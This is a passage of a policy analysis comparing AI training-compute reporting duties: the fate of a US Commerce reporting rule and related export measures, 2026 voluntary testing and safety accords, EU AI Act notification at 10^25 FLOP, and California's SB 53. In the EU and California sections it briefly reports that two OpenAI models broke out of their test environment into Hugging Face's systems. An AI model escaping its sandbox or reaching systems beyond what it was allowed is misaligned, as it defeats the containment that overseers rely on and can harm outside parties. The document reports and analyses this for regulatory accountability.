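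It is less clear whether BIS ever formally withdrew the proposal. An agency that abandons a draft rule can publish a notice withdrawing it, but no such notice is known. The proposal (Regulation Identifier Number 0694-AJ55) is also not among the nine Commerce Department entries in the government's *Regulatory Reform Report*, which lists 646 deregulatory actions completed in fiscal year 2025. The only BIS entry concerns firearms licenses. This is weak evidence that BIS had not withdrawn the proposal by then, since an agency might not count withdrawing a proposal as a completed action. The draft also named Biden's order as part of its legal authority, so any later administration that wanted to revive it would at least have to rewrite that part.

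Companies that had fully answered the January 2024 survey had no further duty under it. A company that had ignored it was in a less certain position, because the survey rested on section 705 as well as on Biden's order, and revoking the order did not automatically cancel a demand that BIS had already made under the act. BIS has not announced any decision to release companies from the survey, but it has not announced any attempt to collect missing answers either, and in practice the obligation had ended by early 2025.

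### Two related Commerce measures

Commerce worked on two other AI measures in the same period, one about foreign customers of US cloud companies and the other about exports. Each fell short of working practice in a different way.

| Measure | Legal form | Main requirement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rule | Proposed, September 2024 | Developers and cluster owners notify BIS every quarter | Never final; no withdrawal notice known |
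| Cloud-customer rule | Proposed, January 2024 | Cloud companies identify foreign customers and report some who train large models | No final version known |
| AI diffusion rule | Interim final rule, January 2025 | Exporters obtain licenses for advanced chips and some model weights | Commerce stopped enforcement in May 2025 but had not rescinded the rule a year later |

The cloud-customer proposal would have required cloud providers to check the identity of foreign customers and tell Commerce when one of them trained a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. It would have complemented BIS's proposed quarterly rule, which applied to US persons, by covering foreign developers that had no reason to volunteer information to Washington. The cloud proposal also had an older legal basis, an order on malicious cyber activity that Trump signed on January 19, 2021, at the end of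 his first term. Revoking Biden's order did not cancel Trump's, but Commerce is not known to have completed the rule.

The AI diffusion rule went much further than either proposal. It aimed to control the spread of advanced AI by requiring licenses to export the most powerful chips and the weights of the most advanced models. The controls on weights used the same threshold of 10^26 operations and exempted models whose weights anyone could download. Commerce issued the rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. Export control law gives the department more freedom to do this than most agencies have. The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until May 15.

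On May 13, two days before that date, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The department also said it was rescinding the rule, but one version of its press release used the word "announced" for the rescission and the other used "initiated". Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to examine the announcement.

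In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), published a year after the press release, GAO found that Commerce had not taken the steps needed to rescind the rule, so the rule remained legally in effect. GAO also found that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress before applying. Commerce had replied that it was only explaining how it would use its discretion, but GAO rejected this because the department had suspended the whole rule for everyone, without setting priorities or weighing individual cases. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the diffusion rule, even though nobody was enforcing it.

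Commerce's work on a successor has also been confusing. BIS sent the White House a final rule for review on February 26, 2026, then withdrew it on March 13. *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) quoted an official agenda that described the measure as rescinding parts of the diffusion rule and streamlining exports. But *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) described the withdrawn text as a draft that would have required US approval for AI chip exports worldwide. In July, BIS still planned to issue an AI export measure that year, according to *US Commerce hints at copper inclusions process, AI export control plan* (MLex, 2026).

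Commerce adopted the diffusion rule and published it in the Code of Federal Regulations, which it never did with the reporting rule. The diffusion rule still stopped working in practice once a new administration opposed it. A final reporting rule might therefore have ended the same way, with companies still legally required to report but nobody at BIS reading the reports they emailed.

### Voluntary arrangements in 2026

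By the summer of 2026 the Trump administration also wanted to learn about powerful models early, mainly because of their hacking abilities. The Commerce Department already ran a voluntary program for testing models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic joined first, and Google, Microsoft and xAI later agreed to give the government access, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave security agencies a central role in a broader voluntary program.

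The new scheme's stated test is based on a model's cyber capabilities rather than compute. The order gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to develop a classified process for measuring those capabilities and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency decides whether each model qualifies. Developers can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, they can offer the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft had asked for 90 days.

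In one respect, officials could learn more under the 2026 order than under BIS's rule, because government experts can examine the model themselves instead of relying on a company's own account of its tests. But they may see it only after training has finished, and only if the developer chooses to take part. Because the test is classified, a developer can't apply it to its own plans as it could a published threshold of 10^26 operations. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. That wording doesn't rule out reporting duties, but the order creates none.

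Outsiders can't easily tell how quickly the scheme began to work. On September 9, 39 days after the deadline, advocacy groups wrote to Trump asking the administration to publish the scheme's framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) warned about a confidential process that gave the government priority access to frontier systems. There was similar secrecy around the BIS survey two years earlier.

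A second voluntary arrangement followed on September 29. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord set no deadlines. The companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on December 3, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, listed them:

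| Deadline | Commitment by each company |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

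The first deadlines fall 93 days after the signing, about as long as Commerce was given to issue its survey under Biden's order. But none of the listed commitments requires a company to tell the government about a training run, and a company that missed a date would face no legal penalty. The controls are meant to monitor a model's alignment and ensure it does not "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies have to hire their auditors by the end of December, but Stan noted that no date had been set for the auditors to finish their work.

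## A duty that applied a year before it could be enforced: EU notification at 10^25 FLOP

The European Union put its reporting duty into a statute, the AI Act, so it doesn't depend on one leader's order or on companies' goodwill. Since August 2, 2025, anyone training a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 FLOP for the European market has had to notify the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The Commission could not fine companies for failing to do so until a year later, on August 2, 2026. Companies whose models were on the market before the duty began have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The duty began to apply 438 days after the final vote on the Act and became enforceable 803 days after it.

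### From regulating uses to regulating models

The Commission's draft of the AI Act, proposed on April 21, 2021, had no compute threshold. It sorted AI systems by what people used them for. For example, software that screened job applicants or graded exams was high-risk, so its maker would have to test and document it. A model with no particular purpose had no obvious place in this scheme.

The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, added general-purpose systems to its version of the AI Act in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The European Parliament added duties for "foundation models" in June 2023. Neither version used training compute as a trigger. Negotiators introduced the compute threshold in the final talks, in which France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for such models and proposed codes of conduct instead. The compromise placed light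 duties on all general-purpose models and heavier ones on the most capable. Parliament and Council reached political agreement on December 9, 2023, and set the line between the two groups at 10^25 FLOP.

The text that national ambassadors endorsed on February 2, 2024, already contained the two-week notification deadline. Parliament approved the Act on March 13 and the Council on May 21, and it entered into force on August 1. The Act took 37 months from proposal to final approval, but the compute threshold was in the agreed text for only the last five.

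Under Article 113, the chapter on general-purpose models, which includes the notification duty, applied 12 months after the Act entered into force. The exception was Article 101, which allows fines on the companies that provide these models. The Commission's powers to demand documents, test models and order changes fell under the Act's general starting date, another 12 months later. Lawmakers therefore chose the year without enforcement when they wrote the Act, and it did not result from a missed deadline.

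A later amendment did not change these dates. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. Parliament and Council adopted the AI part on July 8, 2026, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks its changes in the text. The amendment delayed most rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products by 12 months, to August 2, 2028. 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that enforcement against model providers still began on August 2, 2026. The European Commission's current text of Article 52 marks no amendment. The main reason for delaying the high-risk rules did not apply to notification, because a developer can count its training compute without a technical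 standard.

### How Articles 51 and 52 work

Under the Act, a company is a model's provider if it develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A model that can generate language, images or video normally counts as general-purpose under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. Its provider must keep technical documentation, among other things, but does not have to notify anyone.

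Article 51 classifies a general-purpose AI model as one with systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can change this threshold, or add benchmarks to it, through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that doesn't have to go through the full legislative process.

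Under Article 52, providers must give notice "without delay" and within two weeks at most. The two weeks can start before the model meets the threshold, as soon as "it becomes known" that it will. The notice only has to give the estimated compute and describe how the provider estimated it, including any approximations.

A provider may argue with its notice that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. The Commission advises it to submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished, and details such as the model's architecture, size and training data. Planned safeguards do not help, because the Commission regards them as managing a risk that the model still poses. The best argument is usually that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission treats that standard as changing over time and considers how far the model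 exceeds the threshold, so avoiding the systemic-risk classification should become easier each year for models just above 10^25 FLOP as the leading models improve.

Once a model meets the condition, the provider must evaluate it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, even during a challenge. Before the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, it must send the provider a draft decision and hear its reply. If the Commission accepts the arguments, these duties end on the day the provider learns of the decision, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

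The Commission can also classify a model without a notification from its provider. It may do so because the provider failed to notify, or because a model below the threshold has equivalent impact or capabilities, judged by criteria such as the number of users and access to tools. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can prompt such a decision with a formal alert.

The date the duties begin depends on why the model is covered. If a model crosses the threshold, they apply from that day even if the provider conceals it, and the provider may also be fined for the concealment. If the Commission designates a smaller model, they apply only from the day the provider learns of the decision, and the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

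The duty to notify depends on a connection to the European market. Under the guidelines, providers should give notice if they are training or planning a model "with a view to placing" it there. The European Commission says in its online FAQ that internal use can qualify, at least if it is essential to a product or service for others in the EU or affects people's rights there. That leaves room for dispute about whether the duty covers a very large model that a developer uses only to speed up its own research, even though such a model may be the most capable in existence.

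### What counts toward 10^25 FLOP

The July 2025 guidelines sort a developer's computation like this:

| Counts toward the total | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other computation that updates the model's parameters | Evaluations and red-teaming |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
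| Training that produced existing weights which the developer merges into the model or starts from | Training a parent model from which the new model learns by distillation |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning |
| | Research that improves the model only through what the staff learned |

Synthetic data can decide the result. Suppose a provider spends 7 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training and 1.5 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning. It also has an older in-house model write training examples, at a cost of 2 × 10^24, and keeps one in ten. The total is

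(7 + 1.5 + 2) × 10^24 = 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP,

so the provider has to notify. If it counted only the examples it kept, the total would be 8.7 × 10^24 and it would not.

The estimate excludes the compute that trained the older model, however large it was. This makes estimating easier, because a developer does not have to trace the origin of every dataset, but it makes the threshold a weaker measure of ability. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a large one and can acquire much of its skill with a fraction of the compute. A provider could therefore build a strong model without coming near 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission would have to find it some other way.

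The guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. Many chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a developer that switches to 8-bit on these chips reaches the threshold in about half the time.

### When a provider "knows"

The Commission reads "becomes known" broadly and says a provider may have to notify once it can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to cross the threshold. It relies on recital 112, an explanatory passage of the Act about the planning that large runs require. If the provider's estimate before the main run exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the two-week notification period begins. If not, the provider must keep monitoring its actual and expected compute for the rest of the model's life.

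The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with authority. A canceled plan would test the Commission's reading. Suppose that on March 2 a company approves a dense model with 300 billion parameters and 8 trillion training tokens. The standard formula gives

6 × (3 × 10^11) × (8 × 10^12) ≈ 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP,

and the company has until March 16 to notify. On March 9, before it has written to the AI Office, it cuts the training data to 5 trillion tokens to save money. The new estimate is 9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold.

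The company can argue that it no longer owes a notice, because Article 52 applies where a model "meets the condition" and this one won't. It is also odd to say the company knew the model would cross the threshold when that turned out to be false. The Commission could answer that, as of March 2, the model was likely to cross it, and that a company acting "without delay" would have given notice before March 9. Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines settles the point. The company's argument seems stronger if it changed its plan within the two weeks. If it let March 16 pass, started the full-size run and cut it short in April, it would have ignored the duty for weeks while still expecting to cross the threshold.

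A company that has already notified the AI Office is in a safer position. The heavier duties begin only when the model meets the condition, so they don't apply if training stops at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the company can send the office its new figure. Since a notice contains little more than a number and a method, correcting one should be much easier than resolving a dispute about what the company knew and when.

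The smaller run could still cross the threshold later. If the company spends another 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP on reinforcement learning six months after release, the cumulative total reaches 1.05 × 10^25 and the company has to notify. The model could even have crossed the threshold already, because the company's estimate is allowed a 30% margin of error. In that case the company would have done nothing wrong if 9 × 10^24 was its best judgment.

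Providers should report plans, so some notices will concern runs that developers later shrank or abandoned. The number of notices therefore may not match the number of models above the threshold.

### Modified models and new versions

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if it uses more than a third as much compute as the original took to train. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than most companies use to train a new model. A company that can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. If a company exceeds the limit for such a model, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, and the company must notify the Commission. In July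 2025 the Commission thought that few modifications used enough compute to exceed the limit.

The one-third rule leaves a gap near the threshold. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24, the finished model has used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The second company is not the provider because it added less than a third. The first company's own model remains below the threshold. Under the guidelines, neither company has to notify the Commission. The Commission could still designate the model, but only after learning of it some other way.

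When the original provider does the extra training, however, the Commission treats every version from the same pre-training run as the same model, even if the company sells it under a new name. It adopted this rule for legal certainty, because developers change their models constantly and nobody has found a good way to decide when a change creates a new model.

This rule can also postpone the duty. Article 111 gives providers until August 2, 2027, to comply for models placed on the market before August 2, 2025. The Commission accepts in its FAQ that a version released "now" may still qualify for the later deadline if it descends from an older model. Two products launched on the same day in 2026 can therefore have different deadlines, and outsiders may be unable to tell which applies without unpublished details of the training process.

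### The year without penalties

The guidelines set the first practical deadline at August 16, 2025. It applied to providers that had trained, were training or were planning a model above the threshold on August 2 and intended to release it afterward. The Commission called notification "straightforward" and expected to receive notices "without any further delay", but it promised to assume good faith from companies that needed more time for complex work such as assessing systemic risks.

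Providers file notices through EU SEND, a European Commission platform for sending confidential documents. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a web page that accompanies the full guidelines, tells them to use the same platform for incident reports, safety frameworks and requests for reassessment. The date the AI Office began accepting notices there is not public.

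Most leading developers relied on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice for the more complex duties. Independent experts drafted this voluntary document, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs and follows the Code can use it to show that it meets the corresponding parts of the Act. A company that does not sign has to explain how its own measures meet the law and can expect more requests for information. Article 52 requires notification whether or not a company has signed.

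The first signatories of the code of practice, in the summer of 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign (PPC Land, *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*) but was still subject to the Act.

Before its enforcement powers took effect, the Commission summed up the year in a short answer on its help site, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. It stated that most relevant providers had signed the Code and were implementing it, and that the AI Office had "received information" and held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, in which officials discuss with a company how it assesses and reduces the risks of its models. The Commission called these dialogues its first tool of choice and planned to continue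 or even increase them once it could impose penalties.

That answer mentions the duty to notify just before the information received, so the information probably includes notices, but the answer doesn't give their number, senders or dates. No official count is known. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. No such list is known to have appeared by early December 2026, 16 months after the duty began. The list would be the simplest public check on the scheme, because anyone could see whether a well-known model was missing. Trade secrets might justify leaving out a model that its developer has not announced, but they are a weak reason for leaving out models already on sale.

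### The use of enforcement powers since August 2026

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand information, inspect models, order changes and impose fines. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €300 million for failing to file a one-page notice.

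On August 24, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, 22 days after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Office expected companies to have checked by then whether their models were general-purpose and whether they posed systemic risk. Companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about their safety duties.

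Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed that this was the first use of the new powers, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they prevented people or AI from stealing their models, what access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored a model after release. Virkkunen did not name these developers. She said others had received no safety request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. None of the questions she described concerned a missing notice. If a company ignores such a request, the Commission must send a second, stronger one before it can fine the company.

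These requests followed a dispute about how much the AI Office knew. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from outside their test environment. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, as 高 reported. According to a separate Euractiv headline, OpenAI had notified the EU of the hack under the Act. Both accounts could be true if the report came after the blog post, or if it reached the AI Office without Benifei's knowledge. Incident reporting is a separate duty from notifying the Commission about compute, but the episode shows how little outsiders, including lawmakers who worked on the Act, can learn from a confidential system.

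The Commission's language has since become tougher. On September 11 its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported. But by early December it was not known to have fined any provider of a general-purpose model or designated a model that its provider had failed to report. The EU's record on the five milestones is therefore incomplete:

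| Milestone | Date for the EU notification duty | Days after adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | May 21, 2024 | 0 |
| Applying | August 2, 2025; August 2, 2027, for models already on the market | 438; 1,168 |
| Channel open | EU SEND is in use; opening date not public | Unknown |
| Reports received | Probably between August 2025 and July 2026; no official date | Between 438 and about 800 |
| Enforceable | August 2, 2026, except for models already on the market | 803 |

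### Whether the year of grace was justified

The best reason for delaying enforcement by a year is that the Commission itself was not ready. In its 2024 Q&A, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, the Commission was still promising guidance on how it would classify models with systemic risk. It opened a consultation on April 22, 2025, and published the guidelines on July 18, 15 days before the duty applied. The Code of Practice was due on May 2 and appeared on July 10. The template for reporting serious incidents came out on November 4, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, three months after companies had to start reporting them. Procedural rules for general-purpose models were still among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to MLex's *EU Commission sets out priorities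 for AI Act implementation*.

The AI Office also needed people who could evaluate what companies sent. Days before enforcement began, its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In a 2026 reply to a member of Parliament, Virkkunen said the AI safety unit had more than 40 staff and the whole office more than 140, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work*. The figures of 36 and more than 40 may reflect different dates or ways of counting. Either is small for a unit that has to evaluate the world's most advanced models. Two months after enforcement began, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of its pace and resources.

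All this is a good reason to delay penalties for inadequate risk assessments. A company can hardly build a safety program in 15 days, and the Commission would have struggled to defend a fine for misunderstanding rules it had only just explained. The Commission also acknowledged in its guidelines that there were few outside evaluators and that their methods might be inconsistent at first.

The case is much weaker for notification. A provider only has to send a compute estimate and its method, and it already needs to know its compute to book the chips. The late guidance settled questions about synthetic data and modified models, but these matter mostly near the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, exceeds the threshold under any reasonable method. The two-week deadline had been in the agreed text since early 2024, which gave large developers about 18 months to prepare. Receiving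 a short notice also takes far fewer staff than evaluating a model.

Lawmakers could have made notification enforceable in August 2025 and postponed penalties only for the other duties. They had already staggered the Commission's powers, but in a less useful way. From August 2025 the Commission could take decisions under Article 52, including designating a model whose provider had not notified it. But it could not formally demand information until a year later, so it had to learn of such a model from public sources, voluntary contacts or an expert alert. Even then, it could not yet fine the provider for failing to notify or enforce the duties that followed from designation.

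The delay also confused people about whether the duty existed. On the day the Commission published its guidelines, Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) reported that companies had until August 2026 to comply, but only enforcement had to wait until then. A compliance officer at a large laboratory would have known the difference, but a smaller company about to train its first model above the threshold might not have, and it was also less likely to be in regular contact with the AI Office.

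Even a provider that understood the rules had little to lose by waiting. The Commission warned that it would fine providers who were "not fully compliant" on August 2, 2026, which suggests that a notice due in August 2025 could have arrived 11 months late without a penalty. By then the provider might have released the model and started on its successor.

One argument for the grace year is that the AI Office was dealing with a small group of well-known companies, most of which had signed the Code and wanted a good relationship with their regulator. The biggest developers probably submitted notices for those reasons. There is less reason to expect that companies outside the dialogues did, and the legal duty matters most for them. Without a count of notices or a list of models, nobody outside the Commission can tell how many of these companies reported on time.

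## Disclosure without notice of training: California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and its duties and penalties both took effect 94 days later, on January 1, 2026, with no year-long grace period for developers. The law does not require a company to announce that it is training a large model. It also defines a reportable incident narrowly. After AI models broke into other organizations' systems in 2026, state officials concluded that, under this definition, OpenAI did not have to report the best-known case to them.

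### From a vetoed safety bill to a disclosure law

State Senator Scott Wiener's first attempt, SB 1047, went well beyond reporting. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, it would have required developers to determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, hire outside auditors every year, and keep a way to shut a model down. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. OpenAI's leaders opposed it, and eight California members of Congress told Governor Newsom that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical". Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024.

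In a veto message quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which "could give the public a false sense of security". That objection applies to any compute threshold, yet the law he signed exactly a year later, SB 53, has the same threshold and reserves its heavier duties for large companies. SB 53 does place a lighter burden on those companies, since it has no audit or shutdown requirement.

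Newsom convened an expert working group on frontier models, which published its final report in June 2025. Senator Scott Wiener already had a smaller bill before the Legislature, on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. On July 9 he announced amendments that turned the bill into a disclosure measure based on the group's "trust, but verify" approach, as his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* describes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the new version "light-touch" because it set no safety standards. It only required developers to explain whether and how they managed catastrophic risks.

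Legislators then weakened the bill further, after lobbying by the technology industry, as Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported. A legislative analysis published by the California Legislature lists most of the final changes:

| Provision | Earlier version in 2025 | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Risk assessments for models used internally | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
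| Some categories of reportable incident | Did not require actual harm | Require actual harm |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |

Only the last change made the law broader. The Assembly made so many changes on the floor that its privacy committee had to hear the bill again on September 11. According to a transcript from CalMatters (2025), the chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, let two witnesses on each side speak for two minutes each. Newsom signed the bill 18 days later. The narrower definition of an incident, which mattered most in the law's first year, therefore received little public discussion before it became law.

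### What each company has to do

Under SB 53, anyone above its compute threshold is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up whose revenue passes $500 million during 2026 therefore becomes a large developer on January 1, 2027, and one controlled by a technology giant may count as large from the beginning.

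The text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), sets these reporting duties:

| Duty | Who | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Large frontier developers | From January 1, 2026, with a review at least once a year; material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report | All frontier developers | By the time they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model |
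| Send Cal OES, the state's emergency services office, summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets |
| Report a critical safety incident to Cal OES | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovering it |
| Disclose an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police |

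The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The company must also follow its framework. This gives the attorney general a standard to enforce even though legislators didn't set one, but it also encourages vague drafting, because a company is less likely to violate a framework that commits it to less.

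A smaller developer's transparency report can be short and doesn't have to discuss the model's dangers. It must include the company's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Neither report has to include how much compute the model used, so a reader can't tell from it whether the model was above the threshold. A company may put the required information in a system card, the technical document that most large developers already publish with a new model.

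The summaries for Cal OES cover a period that the transparency reports miss, when a company is using a model internally but hasn't released it. But the duty applies to "any assessment", so a company that makes no assessment has nothing to summarize. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in the LawAI commentary *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that this kind of reporting duty encourages companies to do fewer or weaker assessments unless the law sets a minimum. SB 53 partly addresses this problem by requiring a large developer to describe in its framework how it assesses risk from internal use, and to follow that description. The developer still decides how much assessment to promise.

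Penalties under SB 53 depend on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million each. They apply if a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue to collect them. A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue just above $500 million and 0.01% for one with $10 billion, compared with a maximum of 3% under the EU's AI Act. Fines for several violations would add up, and a public lawsuit over safety would probably worry a large developer more than the fine.

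SB 53's civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the attorney general can't recover the penalty from them if they fail to do so. A well-funded start-up can raise the roughly $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimated for a run of 10^26 operations long before its revenue reaches that threshold.

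The law also protects employees who assess or manage safety risks if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority that their employer has broken it. This protection applies at developers of any size. It may be the state's best chance of learning that a report is missing, because officials at Cal OES can't easily tell that a company has failed to report on a model nobody outside it has heard of.

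### No notice when training starts

Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it begins training a model for which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. That definition would have suited a rule requiring notice of training, but none of the law's deadlines runs from the start or end of training or from the day the model passes 10^26 operations.

Suppose a company with revenue of $2 billion starts a run of 3 × 10^26 operations on February 1. Its website already has a framework that describes its general methods and need not mention the new model. Training ends on May 31, and the company's engineers use the model to write software until it goes on sale on November 15. The transparency report is due that day, more than nine months after training began. Cal OES might learn of the model earlier from one of the confidential summaries, but only if the company had assessed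 the risk of using it internally. If the company abandoned the model in October, it would never have to publish a transparency report on it.

SB 53 is also unclear about models still in training. It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Under a literal reading, a model that has used 8 × 10^25 operations so far isn't yet a frontier model, so its developer might not have to report an incident involving it. But the definition of a frontier developer includes someone who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, which makes sense only if a model can count as one before it is finished. A court would probably prefer this broader reading, since the act requires liberal interpretation. No court is known to have decided the question.

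### What Cal OES has received

SB 53 required Cal OES to set up one channel for incident reports and another for the confidential summaries, but gave no date for opening either. Both now run through a secure portal described on Cal OES's web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Members of the public can also use the portal to report an incident. The page doesn't give the portal's opening date. The first firm public evidence of the portal is from August 10, 2026, when Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told legislators that it had launched, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). The portal may have opened months earlier.

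The staff and budget for the work are also unknown. The portal belongs to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, the part of Cal OES that coordinates the state's response to cyberattacks. Besides handling reports from AI developers, Snow's division was trying to help more than 1,300 water districts improve their security. Cal OES has hired at least one person who studied the law closely. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, notes that Michael Chen, who helped write it, has since moved there.

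At the August hearing, more than seven months after the duties began, Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether any reports had reached the portal. He replied that Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on recent incidents, but gave no number. He also said the center had briefed developers on their duties after those incidents and was still writing procedures for handling serious reports. Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

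Bauer-Kahan's doubt is easier to justify for the summaries than for incident reports. Developers would have had no reason to file incident reports if no incident met the definition. But a large developer that used its frontier models internally, assessed the risks and kept to the standard schedule would have owed its first summary around the start of April and its third around the start of October. Cal OES must keep the summaries confidential, and they are exempt from the California Public Records Act. As with the federal survey of 2024, confidentiality doesn't explain why officials haven't said how many companies filed.

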